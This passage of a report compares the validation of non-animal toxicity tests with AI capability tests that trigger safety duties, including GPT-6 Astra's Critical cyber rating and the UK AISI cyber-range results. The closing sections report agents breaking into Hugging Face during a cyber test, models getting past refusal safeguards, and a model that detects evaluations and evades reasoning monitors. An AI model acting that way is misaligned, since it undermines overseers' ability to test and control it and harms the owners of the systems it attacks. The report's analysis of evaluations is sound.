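The dishes were probably not the main obstacle, because a laboratory can buy different dishes. The test also covers only a small part of what can go wrong in a pregnancy. A chemical may damage the placenta or an organ that forms later, or it may become harmful only after the mother's liver has changed it. Heart muscle cells in a dish would reveal little of this. The Solna report had called for more assurance from tests for harm to the developing fetus than from most others. When ECVAM's advisers endorsed the test, they judged how well it did what its developers claimed. But countries that adopted it as a guideline would have had to accept its data from any qualified laboratory and find a use for the results.

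More recently, OECD staff have taken a similar view. Gourmelon (2023), in *Operational and Financial Aspects of Validation*, writes that it is unrealistic to expect a test of a single mechanism to predict harm in an animal or to replace an animal test. For allergy, the solution was to combine several tests. An equivalent combination for birth defects would need many more tests, because development can go wrong in many more ways.

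### Peer review and agreement between countries

Peer review was a fairly small part of the total. ICCVAM took 13 months each for the mouse allergy test and Corrositex, from submission to published report. The eye tests took about three years, from 2004 to 2007, because the assessors first had to assemble old data from many sources.

Countries usually took longer to agree than reviewers did. The OECD proposed its draft on skin corrosion in 1999 and adopted the final guidelines in 2004. It adopted the mouse allergy guideline two and a half years after American agencies accepted the test. According to Davenport and colleagues, new proposals come up for discussion once a year, so a draft that narrowly misses one meeting may wait a year for the next.

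In the 1990s it was also unclear what countries would want to see. Kojima writes that each group ran its validation studies as it saw fit, so many methods never reached the OECD or failed during its review. His list contains no non-animal health guideline dated between 1984 and 2004. The OECD spent much of that period working out its criteria, so the early tests had to wait for those criteria and then for a decision.

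Some of the time in the table was spent waiting. The last of the early trials of the mouse allergy test came out in 1992, but the test's developers did not propose it to ICCVAM until 1997, the year the standing committee was formed. The European eye study failed in 1995, and ICCVAM did not begin reviewing four of its tests until nine years later. Toxicologists spent part of that time reanalysing the data, but someone could have settled for a narrower claim much earlier, as Germany had with the hen's egg test.

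### Who pays, and who owns the test

Validation studies are cheap compared with the regulation they support. In 2023 the OECD surveyed people who work on them and received 121 replies. Gourmelon (2023), in *OECD Stakeholders' Survey and Workshop on Operational and Financial Aspects of Validation*, puts the cost of one study at about €200,000 to €500,000, depending on the test. The OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* gives the same range but specifies that it excludes staff costs.

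One respondent itemised the cost of a study with three laboratories and 20 chemicals:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparation, coordination, data analysis and report | €50,000–75,000 |
| Testing in three laboratories | €60,000–90,000 |
| Chemical analysis | €35,000–80,000 |
| Buying the chemicals | €20,000–40,000 |

These items add up to between €165,000 and €285,000, slightly different from the total the respondent gave, and testing accounts for only about a third of the sum. Another respondent estimated €300,000 to €400,000 a year for the developer, plus €200,000 for the other laboratories, and thought the work should take no more than two years. Two years of work would cost between €800,000 and €1 million. Staff costs may explain most of the difference from the OECD's range. All these figures are estimates from people who chose to answer a survey, so they are only rough.

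Even €1 million is about 0.3% of the €309 million that the OECD believes Mutual Acceptance of Data saves each year. Gourmelon thinks a basic set of new methods that every country trusts would cost less than €50 million, and €50 million would cover 100 studies at €500,000 each. But governments and companies everywhere share the savings, while whoever wants a particular test validated bears the cost. Academics gain little from validating a test, because journals are not keen to publish the same experiment repeated in three laboratories. Pohl and colleagues point out that academics' contracts are also often too short for the process. Small companies have to persuade investors to pay for validation before they have a product that regulators accept.

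The European Commission paid in full for early validations, such as those of the skin corrosion tests, and later shared the cost with private sponsors. Companies now pay for more and more of the studies themselves. By 2023 EURL ECVAM no longer coordinated validation studies, though it still gave advice, according to Gourmelon. The OECD's *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* records that participants at an OECD workshop in December 2023 called for more public money, including for independent peer review.

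However, lack of money does not explain the longest delays in the table. The skin corrosion study had full public funding, yet two of its tests took 11 and 13 years to become guidelines, while the privately funded kDPRA took three. Lack of money probably does more harm earlier, by keeping promising tests from entering a trial. Those tests have no validation dates, so a comparison of finished cases will understate the problem.

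The effect of patents is harder to assess. Jacobs and colleagues advise developers to settle intellectual property before validation begins, but no delay in the cases here clearly came from a patent. The closest case is skin corrosion, where countries objected to a draft that tied users to particular set-ups.

### The dispute over ICCVAM's pace

By its tenth anniversary in 2008, ICCVAM had become the main American target for complaints about slowness. Jessica Sandler of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, who had strongly supported the committee when it was founded, told Weinhold that its progress had been painfully slow, partly because it made too little use of ECVAM's work. Daniel Krewski, who had chaired a National Research Council committee on the future of toxicity testing, thought ICCVAM's work valuable, but his committee wanted a much larger federal programme, with ICCVAM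 as a step towards it. The *Washington Post* also published a critical article that year, under a headline about how few alternatives to animal testing the United States had.

Birnbaum and Stokes replied in 2010, after Sandler had criticised their editorial and cited the article. They said the article contained many errors and that the newspaper had not published their letter correcting them. By their count, ICCVAM had contributed to the acceptance of 33 methods, 17 of them after its own full evaluation, and regulators had accepted every method it recommended. Four more methods were awaiting a decision.

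Seventeen evaluations in about 12 years is roughly three every two years, a respectable rate for a committee that could only evaluate the tests others sent it. Sandler's complaint about ECVAM still had some basis. ICCVAM published its proposal on EPISKIN and the rat skin test three and a half years after ECVAM endorsed them, even though it relied on the European review. But ICCVAM reviewed Corrositex a year before ECVAM's committee endorsed it.

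In 2013 Birnbaum herself conceded much of the critics' case, writing that regulators' use of alternative methods had lagged behind, that people were increasingly concerned about how few of ICCVAM's recommendations had been put into practice, and that it was time to change the approach. This is consistent with the 2010 claim that regulators had accepted every recommended method. An agency can accept a test in principle while companies keep submitting animal data because they know from experience that it will satisfy the agency's reviewers.

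Under the reform Birnbaum announced, the regulatory agencies would set ICCVAM's agenda instead of her research institute, so that it would evaluate tests they needed. NICEATM would put more effort into computer analysis for Tox21, a joint federal programme of rapid automated testing. The plan was sensible, but an agency's involvement does not guarantee that it will use the results. The EPA, for example, had hardly used the hormone tests it chose and validated itself.

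## Attempts to make validation faster

In April 2023 OECD countries began revising Guidance Document 34, largely because validating a test and adopting it as a guideline took so long. ICCVAM was rewriting its own criteria at the same time and finished first, in March 2024. American and European agencies have since announced several other reforms, but most change who organises or pays for validation and leave the required evidence largely unchanged.

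### Starting from the decision

ICCVAM's new document, *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies*, covers newer and mostly non-animal ways of assessing a chemical's hazard, such as cell tests and computer models. Unusually, it was written by regulators who will have to evaluate the data and make decisions based on them, according to the minutes of ICCVAM's outside advisory committee, SACATM (2025).

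A sponsor starts by defining the context of use, which means the decision the result will inform, the chemicals it applies to and how much depends on it. A company might use the imaginary liver cell test to choose which of 500 chemicals to study first, or an agency might use it to let a pesticide onto the market without a rat study. The agency's use needs much stronger evidence because if the test misses a toxic chemical, the public is exposed to it, whereas the company studies that chemical later than it should have.

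Assessors then weigh the test's biological relevance, its technical characterisation, the integrity of the data and the independent review. The table compares this with the 2005 procedure.

| | Guidance Document 34 (2005) | ICCVAM (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The test's purpose, often to replace a particular animal test | The decision an agency has to make |
| Relevance | Mainly agreement with reference data, usually from animals | Mainly how well the test reflects the relevant biology, usually human; animal data are one possible comparison |
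| Reliability | Repeat tests within and between laboratories, normally in a ring trial | Known accuracy, variability and limits, with as much work between laboratories as the use requires |
| Data | Open to review and normally produced under good laboratory practice | Complete, traceable and open to review |
| Review | Independent peer review of the whole file | Independent review suited to the use |

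The two documents have a lot in common. Under Guidance Document 34, sponsors should also state a purpose, and the necessary level of assurance is judged case by case. The documents differ mainly in the rows on relevance and reliability.

Putting less weight on animal results avoids a problem that held back the eye tests, where even a perfect new test would have scored lower for every error in the rabbit results. But experts then have to judge whether a response in cultured cells reflects what happens in a person, instead of calculating a percentage, and two panels could reasonably disagree. A passing threshold is also harder to set in advance for biological relevance than for sensitivity.

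The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already works this way when it "qualifies" a drug development tool, formally concluding that the tool is reliable for a stated context of use. Its ISTAND programme, which began as a pilot in 2020, includes non-animal tests. An FDA official told the advisory committee that under ISTAND the agency does not expect a comparison with an animal model and prefers to see how a test performs on known compounds.

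But qualification is not especially quick. The FDA aims to review the sponsor's letter of intent in three months, then a plan in six, then the full evidence in ten. That is a total of 19 months, not counting the initial checks or any laboratory work. Tracy Beth Høeg, another FDA official, acknowledged that the programme was inefficient and said drug companies often wrongly believe a test must be qualified before they can submit data from it.

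### The developmental neurotoxicity battery

A group of cell tests for harm to the developing brain shows how regulators can use a method before full validation. In the usual animal study, a laboratory doses pregnant rats and examines their offspring's behaviour and brains. Each cell test covers one part of brain development, such as how young nerve cells multiply, migrate, grow branches or connect.

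This battery fits poorly into the 2005 procedure because no single cell test could predict the result of the rat study. Guidance Document 34 says that sponsors should validate each test in a battery. The OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023) points out that the guidance doesn't specify how, or to what extent.

The rule for combining the tests' results also needs validation, in addition to the tests themselves. Suppose a battery has ten tests, each of which clears 95% of harmless chemicals, and an assessor treats a chemical as suspect if any test is positive. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of harmless chemicals would pass all ten tests (0.95¹⁰), so the battery would flag the other 40%.

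In a study published in 2024, NICEATM scientists nevertheless used the approach to decide which organophosphorus flame retardants to test first. This is a sensible early use because nobody declares a chemical safe based on the result, although a false negative could still delay a study that would have found harm.

The work between laboratories came later. In September 2025, NICEATM was still assembling a set of training chemicals with the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority so that other laboratories could learn to run the battery. In June 2026, the EPA added methods for developmental neurotoxicity to its list of accepted alternatives. The European Commission wants to go further and replace the animal study with cell tests, which Čavoški and colleagues describe as one of its more ambitious short-term aims. A battery good enough to rank flame retardants may not be good enough to replace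 the animal study, and the Commission would be ignoring the main principle of ICCVAM's framework if it relied on the ranking studies alone.

### The dispute over ring trials

Some reformers would make ring trials optional. The trade publication *Chemical Watch* reported in June 2023 that the revision of Guidance Document 34 could remove the need for them. Charles Kovatch, who represents the United States in the OECD's test guideline programme, lists the issue among the top priorities for the revision. In *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, a set of slides for ICCVAM's advisers, Kovatch (2024) asks whether a trial with three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals is always necessary, and whether sponsors need to study how well a method transfers to other laboratories in both prevalidation and validation.

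Kristie Sullivan of the Institute for In Vitro Sciences (IIVS), a non-profit laboratory, told the advisers in 2025 that validation was too slow and its standards too high. According to SACATM, she said that agencies could be using many methods that nobody has validated, and that some uses do not need extensive validation. IIVS sells non-animal tests and would benefit from lower standards, but it also has about 30 years of experience with these tests. Delay also does harm, because regulators meanwhile continue to rely on animal tests that often give different results when repeated.

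Jacobs and colleagues reply that ring trials are indispensable. They argue first that a written protocol can have faults that nobody notices until other laboratories try to follow it, such as the culture dishes that ruined the embryonic stem cell test. They cite a 2016 survey by *Nature* in which more than 70% of over 1,500 scientists said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Those were research experiments rather than standardised tests, so the figure probably exaggerates the problem for a mature protocol.

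Their own list of 11 troubled tests is better evidence, and it gives the stage at which each problem appeared. Six problems appeared during transfer to other laboratories, and two appeared as poor repeatability within a laboratory. Only three appeared when the organisers compared results between laboratories, and one of those is listed with a question mark. The list supports involving several laboratories, since the first ER CALUX test had looked encouraging in the laboratory that led the work. It gives less support for a full trial with many coded chemicals, because a smaller transfer study would probably have exposed most of the faults.

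A small study is much better for catching a bad test than for proving that a test is good. Suppose laboratories compare yes/no results on five chemicals, and their true rate of agreement is 54%, as it was for the MCF-7 breast cancer cell test, which failed validation. They would disagree on at least one chemical 95% of the time (1 − 0.54⁵). But with a true rate of 80%, they would still disagree at least once 67% of the time, so the sponsor could not tell from a single disagreement which kind of test it had. A sponsor could use a study like this to decide whether to continue, and run a larger one only if the intended use required it.

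The histories of KeratinoSens and the fish gill cell test suggest that dropping the ring trial would also save less time than its critics hope. Kovatch gives approximate times for six stages between an existing method and an approved guideline. If the stages run one after another, they take from three years and four months to seven years and nine months in total. The two longest, presumably prevalidation and validation, take one to two years and one to three years. But those two stages include refining the protocol, finding chemicals, analysing the data and writing a report, and a sponsor would have to do most of that even without a ring trial.

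### What happens to Mutual Acceptance of Data

The second argument from Jacobs and colleagues concerns trade. Mutual Acceptance of Data depends on countries trusting that a guideline works in different laboratories. If countries lost that trust, they might ask for repeat studies, including on animals.

This is a good reason to require a ring trial before the OECD adopts a guideline, but not before every use of a test. A national agency can accept a method for its own decisions without obliging other countries to accept it, as the EPA did with its oestrogen receptor model. But a company selling the same chemical in several countries may then have to pay for a second test elsewhere. OECD delegates already seem to accept something like this distinction. In comments before a workshop in December 2022, they generally thought that methods that are hard to transfer were unsuitable for guidelines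 because few laboratories could run them.

Jacobs and colleagues also warn that people may challenge a regulator's decision in court if it rests on a poorly validated test. Legal scholars Čavoški and colleagues partly support this. They find that EU courts usually defer to regulators on scientific questions, and that the precautionary principle sometimes leads to animal testing where the non-animal evidence seems less certain. A company that relied on a lightly validated test could have to pay for an animal study as well.

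Čavoški and colleagues want a faster European route to acceptance alongside the OECD's. They argue that a regulator could reasonably rely on several different methods that all reach the same conclusion, and the people they consulted in earlier research broadly agreed. Confidence would then come from agreement between methods rather than between laboratories. This works only if the methods make different mistakes, but two of the skin allergy tests tended to miss the same allergens.

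### Judging reliability and relevance separately

Jacobs and colleagues suggest keeping only part of the old procedure. Experts would first decide whether a test measures something useful, and a ring trial would then check only whether laboratories can reproduce its results. Validation studies of the early hormone tests had already focused on reliability.

Assessing reliability and relevance separately can reduce the number of test runs. Relevance has to be assessed with many chemicals, but one laboratory may be enough. The several laboratories needed to assess reliability may need to test only a few chemicals. The EPISKIN trial assessed both together, with three laboratories each testing 60 chemicals three times, which took 540 runs. If two of the laboratories had tested only ten chemicals three times each, the total would have been 180 + 60 = 240 runs.

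That saving is realistic only for tests that produce a measurement, because ten yes/no answers are too few to estimate reliably how often laboratories agree. The evidence on relevance would also come from a single laboratory. If that laboratory were the developer's own, others might not match its accuracy.

The greater risk is that a test could be declared reliable before anyone had settled what its results meant. At the 2022 workshop, the OECD asked delegates whether tests that are useful only in combination should have their own section of the guidelines, perhaps with a lighter review. Delegates disagreed about this and about how much accuracy against animal results should count for tests in a battery. The skin allergy tests are reassuring, since three of them became guidelines years before the two-out-of-three rule and now have a clear use. The embryonic stem cell test is less encouraging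 because it was endorsed in Europe but never became a guideline. Assessing reliability separately from relevance seems reasonable as long as experts settle relevance first.

### Revising Guidance Document 34

The United States, the Netherlands and EURL ECVAM are leading the revision of OECD Guidance Document 34. The European Society of Toxicology In Vitro expects it to be finished in 2027 (*Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, 2026). That would be four years after the project began, compared with seven years for the original.

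The main planned change is a set of readiness criteria, which would help to show whether a test is ready for validation, for peer review or for development into a guideline. They are meant to prevent the premature trials that caused many of the delays in the past. Alison Harrill of the EPA, one of the leaders of the revision, described the draft templates in 2025. According to SACATM, they cover:

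- the test's relevance to the regulatory decision;
- how well the developer has characterised the method;
- how the developer manages, evaluates and interprets the data;
- reproducibility within and between laboratories;
- an independent audit.

A separate template for computer models requires developers to describe the algorithm in detail, check the quality of inputs and outputs, record each version of the software and the other software it depends on, and assess the risks. Kovatch suggests that when a machine-learning program combines the results of several tests, the OECD may also have to check that other users can run it and get the same answer. The two-out-of-three allergy rule doesn't need this check because anyone can apply it by hand.

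Harrill used the MCF-7 test to explain why the criteria are needed. Its validation took several years and failed because of minor differences in how the laboratories worked. Warren Casey, ICCVAM's executive director, added that the organisers had identified a probable cause. They did not fix it because the money had run out and they could not be sure it was the only problem. If they had trained the laboratories and checked their technique first, they might have found the differences while they still had money to fix them.

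The criteria would probably help with tests like this one, though not with surprises such as the embryonic stem cell test's culture dishes. OECD delegates also supported an online tool for developers to assess their own methods. But developers who send a test out too early presumably already believe it is ready, so the independent audit is an important part of the plan. A demanding readiness check could also become one more stage. Kovatch suggests that it might replace prevalidation, which would avoid this.

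The revised document will also include more practical advice on training laboratories, guidance on defined approaches, and references to the OECD's principles for tests with patented or otherwise protected parts. As of late 2026, sponsors still have to use the 2005 text.

### What agencies changed in 2026

The National Institutes of Health changed who organises and pays for validation when it announced a new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application on 15 June (NIH, 2026). One of the office's two divisions supports new methods through funding, infrastructure and training. The other, formerly NICEATM, coordinates several agencies' work on evaluating and accepting those methods. The office does not decide what evidence the EPA or the FDA will require.

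It could still make a practical difference, because lack of money helped to end work on the MCF-7 test. A related NIH programme has set up a validation network with more than 50 public, industry and non-profit partners. The network planned to start with four to eight tests and submit the results to the FDA or the EPA. Its tasks include designing and funding studies of whether methods transfer to other laboratories. The NIH is therefore helping to pay for the kind of work that some reformers want to reduce.

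On 2 June, the EPA went further and expanded its list of accepted alternative methods for the first time in five years. It also invited scientists to nominate more. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 13 additions, while Borst's news report *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (2026) counts more than two dozen guidelines, models and other tools. They may be counting grouped entries differently. The additions include methods for eye damage, hormone disruption and fish toxicity, according to IIVS's *Advancing Science & Animal Welfare Together* (2026).

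Some of these, such as the defined approaches for skin allergy, were already international standards, so the EPA was partly catching up. The immediate effect may also be small. The law on industrial chemicals requires the EPA to keep this list, but Beveridge & Diamond note that the agency had not issued a test order under the law's main testing section since October 2024. For pesticides, companies must still meet data requirements that rely heavily on studies in several animal species. Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, argues that progress should be judged by how easily companies can use the listed methods to meet those requirements.

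The FDA's rule of 21 September mostly changes wording. It replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in the regulations on human drugs, so that nobody can read them as requiring animals. FDA (2026) says the rule does not change evidentiary standards or impose new costs. The rule also does not change who organises or pays for validation. The agency also published a database of 25 examples of how companies have used non-animal methods, which may help correct the belief that a method needs formal qualification before companies can use it.

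The European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* in June 2026. It covers 15 areas of regulation. For now it mainly changes who coordinates the work, through a steering team and a group of EU agencies. The Commission promises to adopt or propose legal measures for the roadmap's short-term aims by 2029, and these could eventually change the evidence companies must supply. But new methods must still protect people and the environment as well as current ones do. Čavoški and colleagues criticise the roadmap for setting no dates for ending particular animal tests. They also expect the process to take longer because the roadmap requires validation before acceptance. The Commission relies largely on the revision of Guidance Document 34 to speed up validation itself.

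### Has acceptance become faster?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these reforms has shortened the time to acceptance. In 2024 slides, Kovatch proposed that ICCVAM measure the steps of validation, and in 2025 a speaker from People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals asked for public figures on the use of animal and non-animal methods. No agency seems to have published figures that compare validation times before and after the reforms.

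The newer tests in the previous section reached adoption sooner than the older ones, but the OECD had adopted all of them by 2022, before ICCVAM published its framework. The use of the neurotoxicity battery suggests that American agencies will now accept some methods earlier for limited purposes, which is different from completing validation sooner.

Early figures could also mislead. Suppose ten tests enter validation in 2024 and take 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 years, an average of 7.5. By 2030 only the four quickest would be finished, averaging 4.5 years, and someone who looked only at those might conclude that the reforms had worked. A fair comparison would have to follow every test that entered validation in a given year, including those whose sponsors gave up.

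## AI tests that trigger safety obligations, and how far they have been validated

AI developers and lawmakers have attached duties to the results of AI tests without first agreeing on how to validate the tests. An AI trigger test is an evaluation of an AI model whose result activates a legal duty or a commitment in a developer's safety framework. The aim is to apply expensive safeguards only to models that could do serious harm.

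### Three triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

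A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and each test has an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a deeper study. Company leaders make the final decision. Because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, an indicative threshold is looser than a toxicologist's prediction model, and two groups with the same scores could classify an AI model differently.

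In its framework, OpenAI asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of positive results that are correct. OpenAI gives no target for either, and both would be hard to calculate because that would require a set of models whose true capability was already known.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code requires more of evaluations than OpenAI's framework does. They need "internal validity" (the result is right for the test setting), "external validity" (it holds outside that setting) and "reproducibility". These criteria overlap heavily with relevance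 and reliability, but the code sets no pass marks. Its reproducibility requirement is also fairly modest, because it only covers getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, whereas each laboratory in a ring trial has to set up the test for itself.

The EU AI Act (2024) has a trigger that needs no capability test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A common approximation puts training at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data:

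operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the duties apply. Two people with the same training records should get nearly the same answer, so the measure is very reliable. Its relevance is weaker, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model is an exception and letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

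A company's own thresholds can also become legally binding, because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September the company gave the model that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had done so.

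Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in doing so. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The definition doesn't settle whether a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, so that is a matter of judgment.

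The rating had consequences, though a test score was not their only cause. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release while it strengthened safeguards. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. It restarted a large training run under new security requirements on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. By then it was already revising the rules, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

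OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results required. The sponsor of a toxicity test has similar freedom, but regulators then make their own judgment. OpenAI did act on a suspicion before it finished testing, which is more cautious than waiting for a confirmed result.

### From a small network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself, planning the attack and recovering when a step fails. The institute's main range in early 2026 was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude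 Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The model starts on a computer attached to the network, with no login details, and must obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division.

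The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

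A mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and plans to test that starting point separately from a fully external one.

The institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly the part about devising a new attack from a general goal. The models had to invent much of the attack. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The router mistake somewhat weakens the evidence that they can do this to a "hardened target". But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the mistake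 did not make the task easy.

OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra the rating three months earlier, so the range served as a fairly quick outside check, not as the trigger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute ran its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model.

### Twelve runs on one network

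The Zero Energy result is like one toxicology laboratory testing one substance 12 times, which is good evidence of repeatability under those conditions. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 74% to 100% on this network and about 7% to 65% on The Last Ones, where the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

The earlier result also shows why a protocol needs to fix the number of attempts. Suppose a rule counts a single success as crossing the threshold, and the model succeeds on 30% of attempts. One attempt would trigger the rule 30% of the time, but ten attempts would trigger it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Counting a single success is reasonable for a hacking test, since a real attacker can also try again. But two testers who follow the same rule with different numbers of attempts could easily disagree about the same model.

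No second laboratory has reported running Zero Energy. Repeating it would cost about $2,000 for 12 runs at the median price, whereas a toxicity validation study costs at least €200,000. Getting access would probably be harder, because a second laboratory would need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and either a copy of the range or instructions for building one. A laboratory that built its own range from written instructions would be unlikely to repeat the router mistake, so a difference in results might reveal the mistake.

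Government institutes have tried joint testing, though on a smaller scale. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Their international network later held an exercise in ten languages and, in 2025, one on AI agents that included cybersecurity tasks. Participants in the agent exercise focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores. These exercises are closer to prevalidation than to a ring trial, and they were not designed to produce an agreement rate that could be compared with the 80% target for toxicity tests.

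*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on consistency. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Some model had already got each question wrong, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary questions.

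Inconsistency matters less when one success is enough to trigger a duty, but a great deal when a developer has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions. If an attacker tried ten variants and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including monitoring. Still, reporting only the average refusal rate makes a safeguard look more reliable than it is against repeated attempts.

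### Whether a score predicts harm

Toxicologists can compare a cell test with results from rabbits or people, however unreliable those are, but AI testers have no comparable reference data for catastrophic cyberattacks, and nobody would want to cause such attacks to get it. Testers instead try to make the task resemble a real attack. Having a model break into a simulated network is a more direct test than asking it a list of questions about hacking, and the OECD defended the older animal tests on similar grounds.

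Zero Energy still differs from a real company in ways that could have raised or lowered the models' results. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, so the runs did not test whether a model could avoid detection. The institute also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly in a simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. All of this probably helped the models. But real networks are usually larger and messier, with cloud services, old equipment and users who make mistakes, so an attacker has more ways in. The models also had no help from people, who could have made them more effective.

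The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. This is appropriate for a capability threshold, and OpenAI's framework calls for it too, since a thief could remove a stolen model's restrictions. But the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Irregular, an outside security company, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's tests, the institute's range and OpenAI's rebuilt benchmark all rank the two models in the same order, which is some evidence that the tests are relevant, but they cannot show at what score the risk becomes critical.

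The evidence on the relevance of AI tests in general is rather poor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that many did not clearly define what they were supposed to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Most of these benchmarks do not trigger safety obligations, but the tests in safety frameworks often rely on similar methods. The AI Security Institute describes one of its other measures, the length of task a model can complete, as an inexact predictor of performance.

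Researchers have occasionally checked a trigger against the real-world ability it is meant to detect. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and developers have mostly tested this with questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, although the models scored well on biology benchmarks.

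That result is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but only about nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025. Trials like this are probably the closest thing AI testing has to human reference data, but the models they test are out of date by the time the results are published.

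### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may detect signs of a test, such as an unrealistic company name or an oddly convenient password, and respond differently than in ordinary use. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

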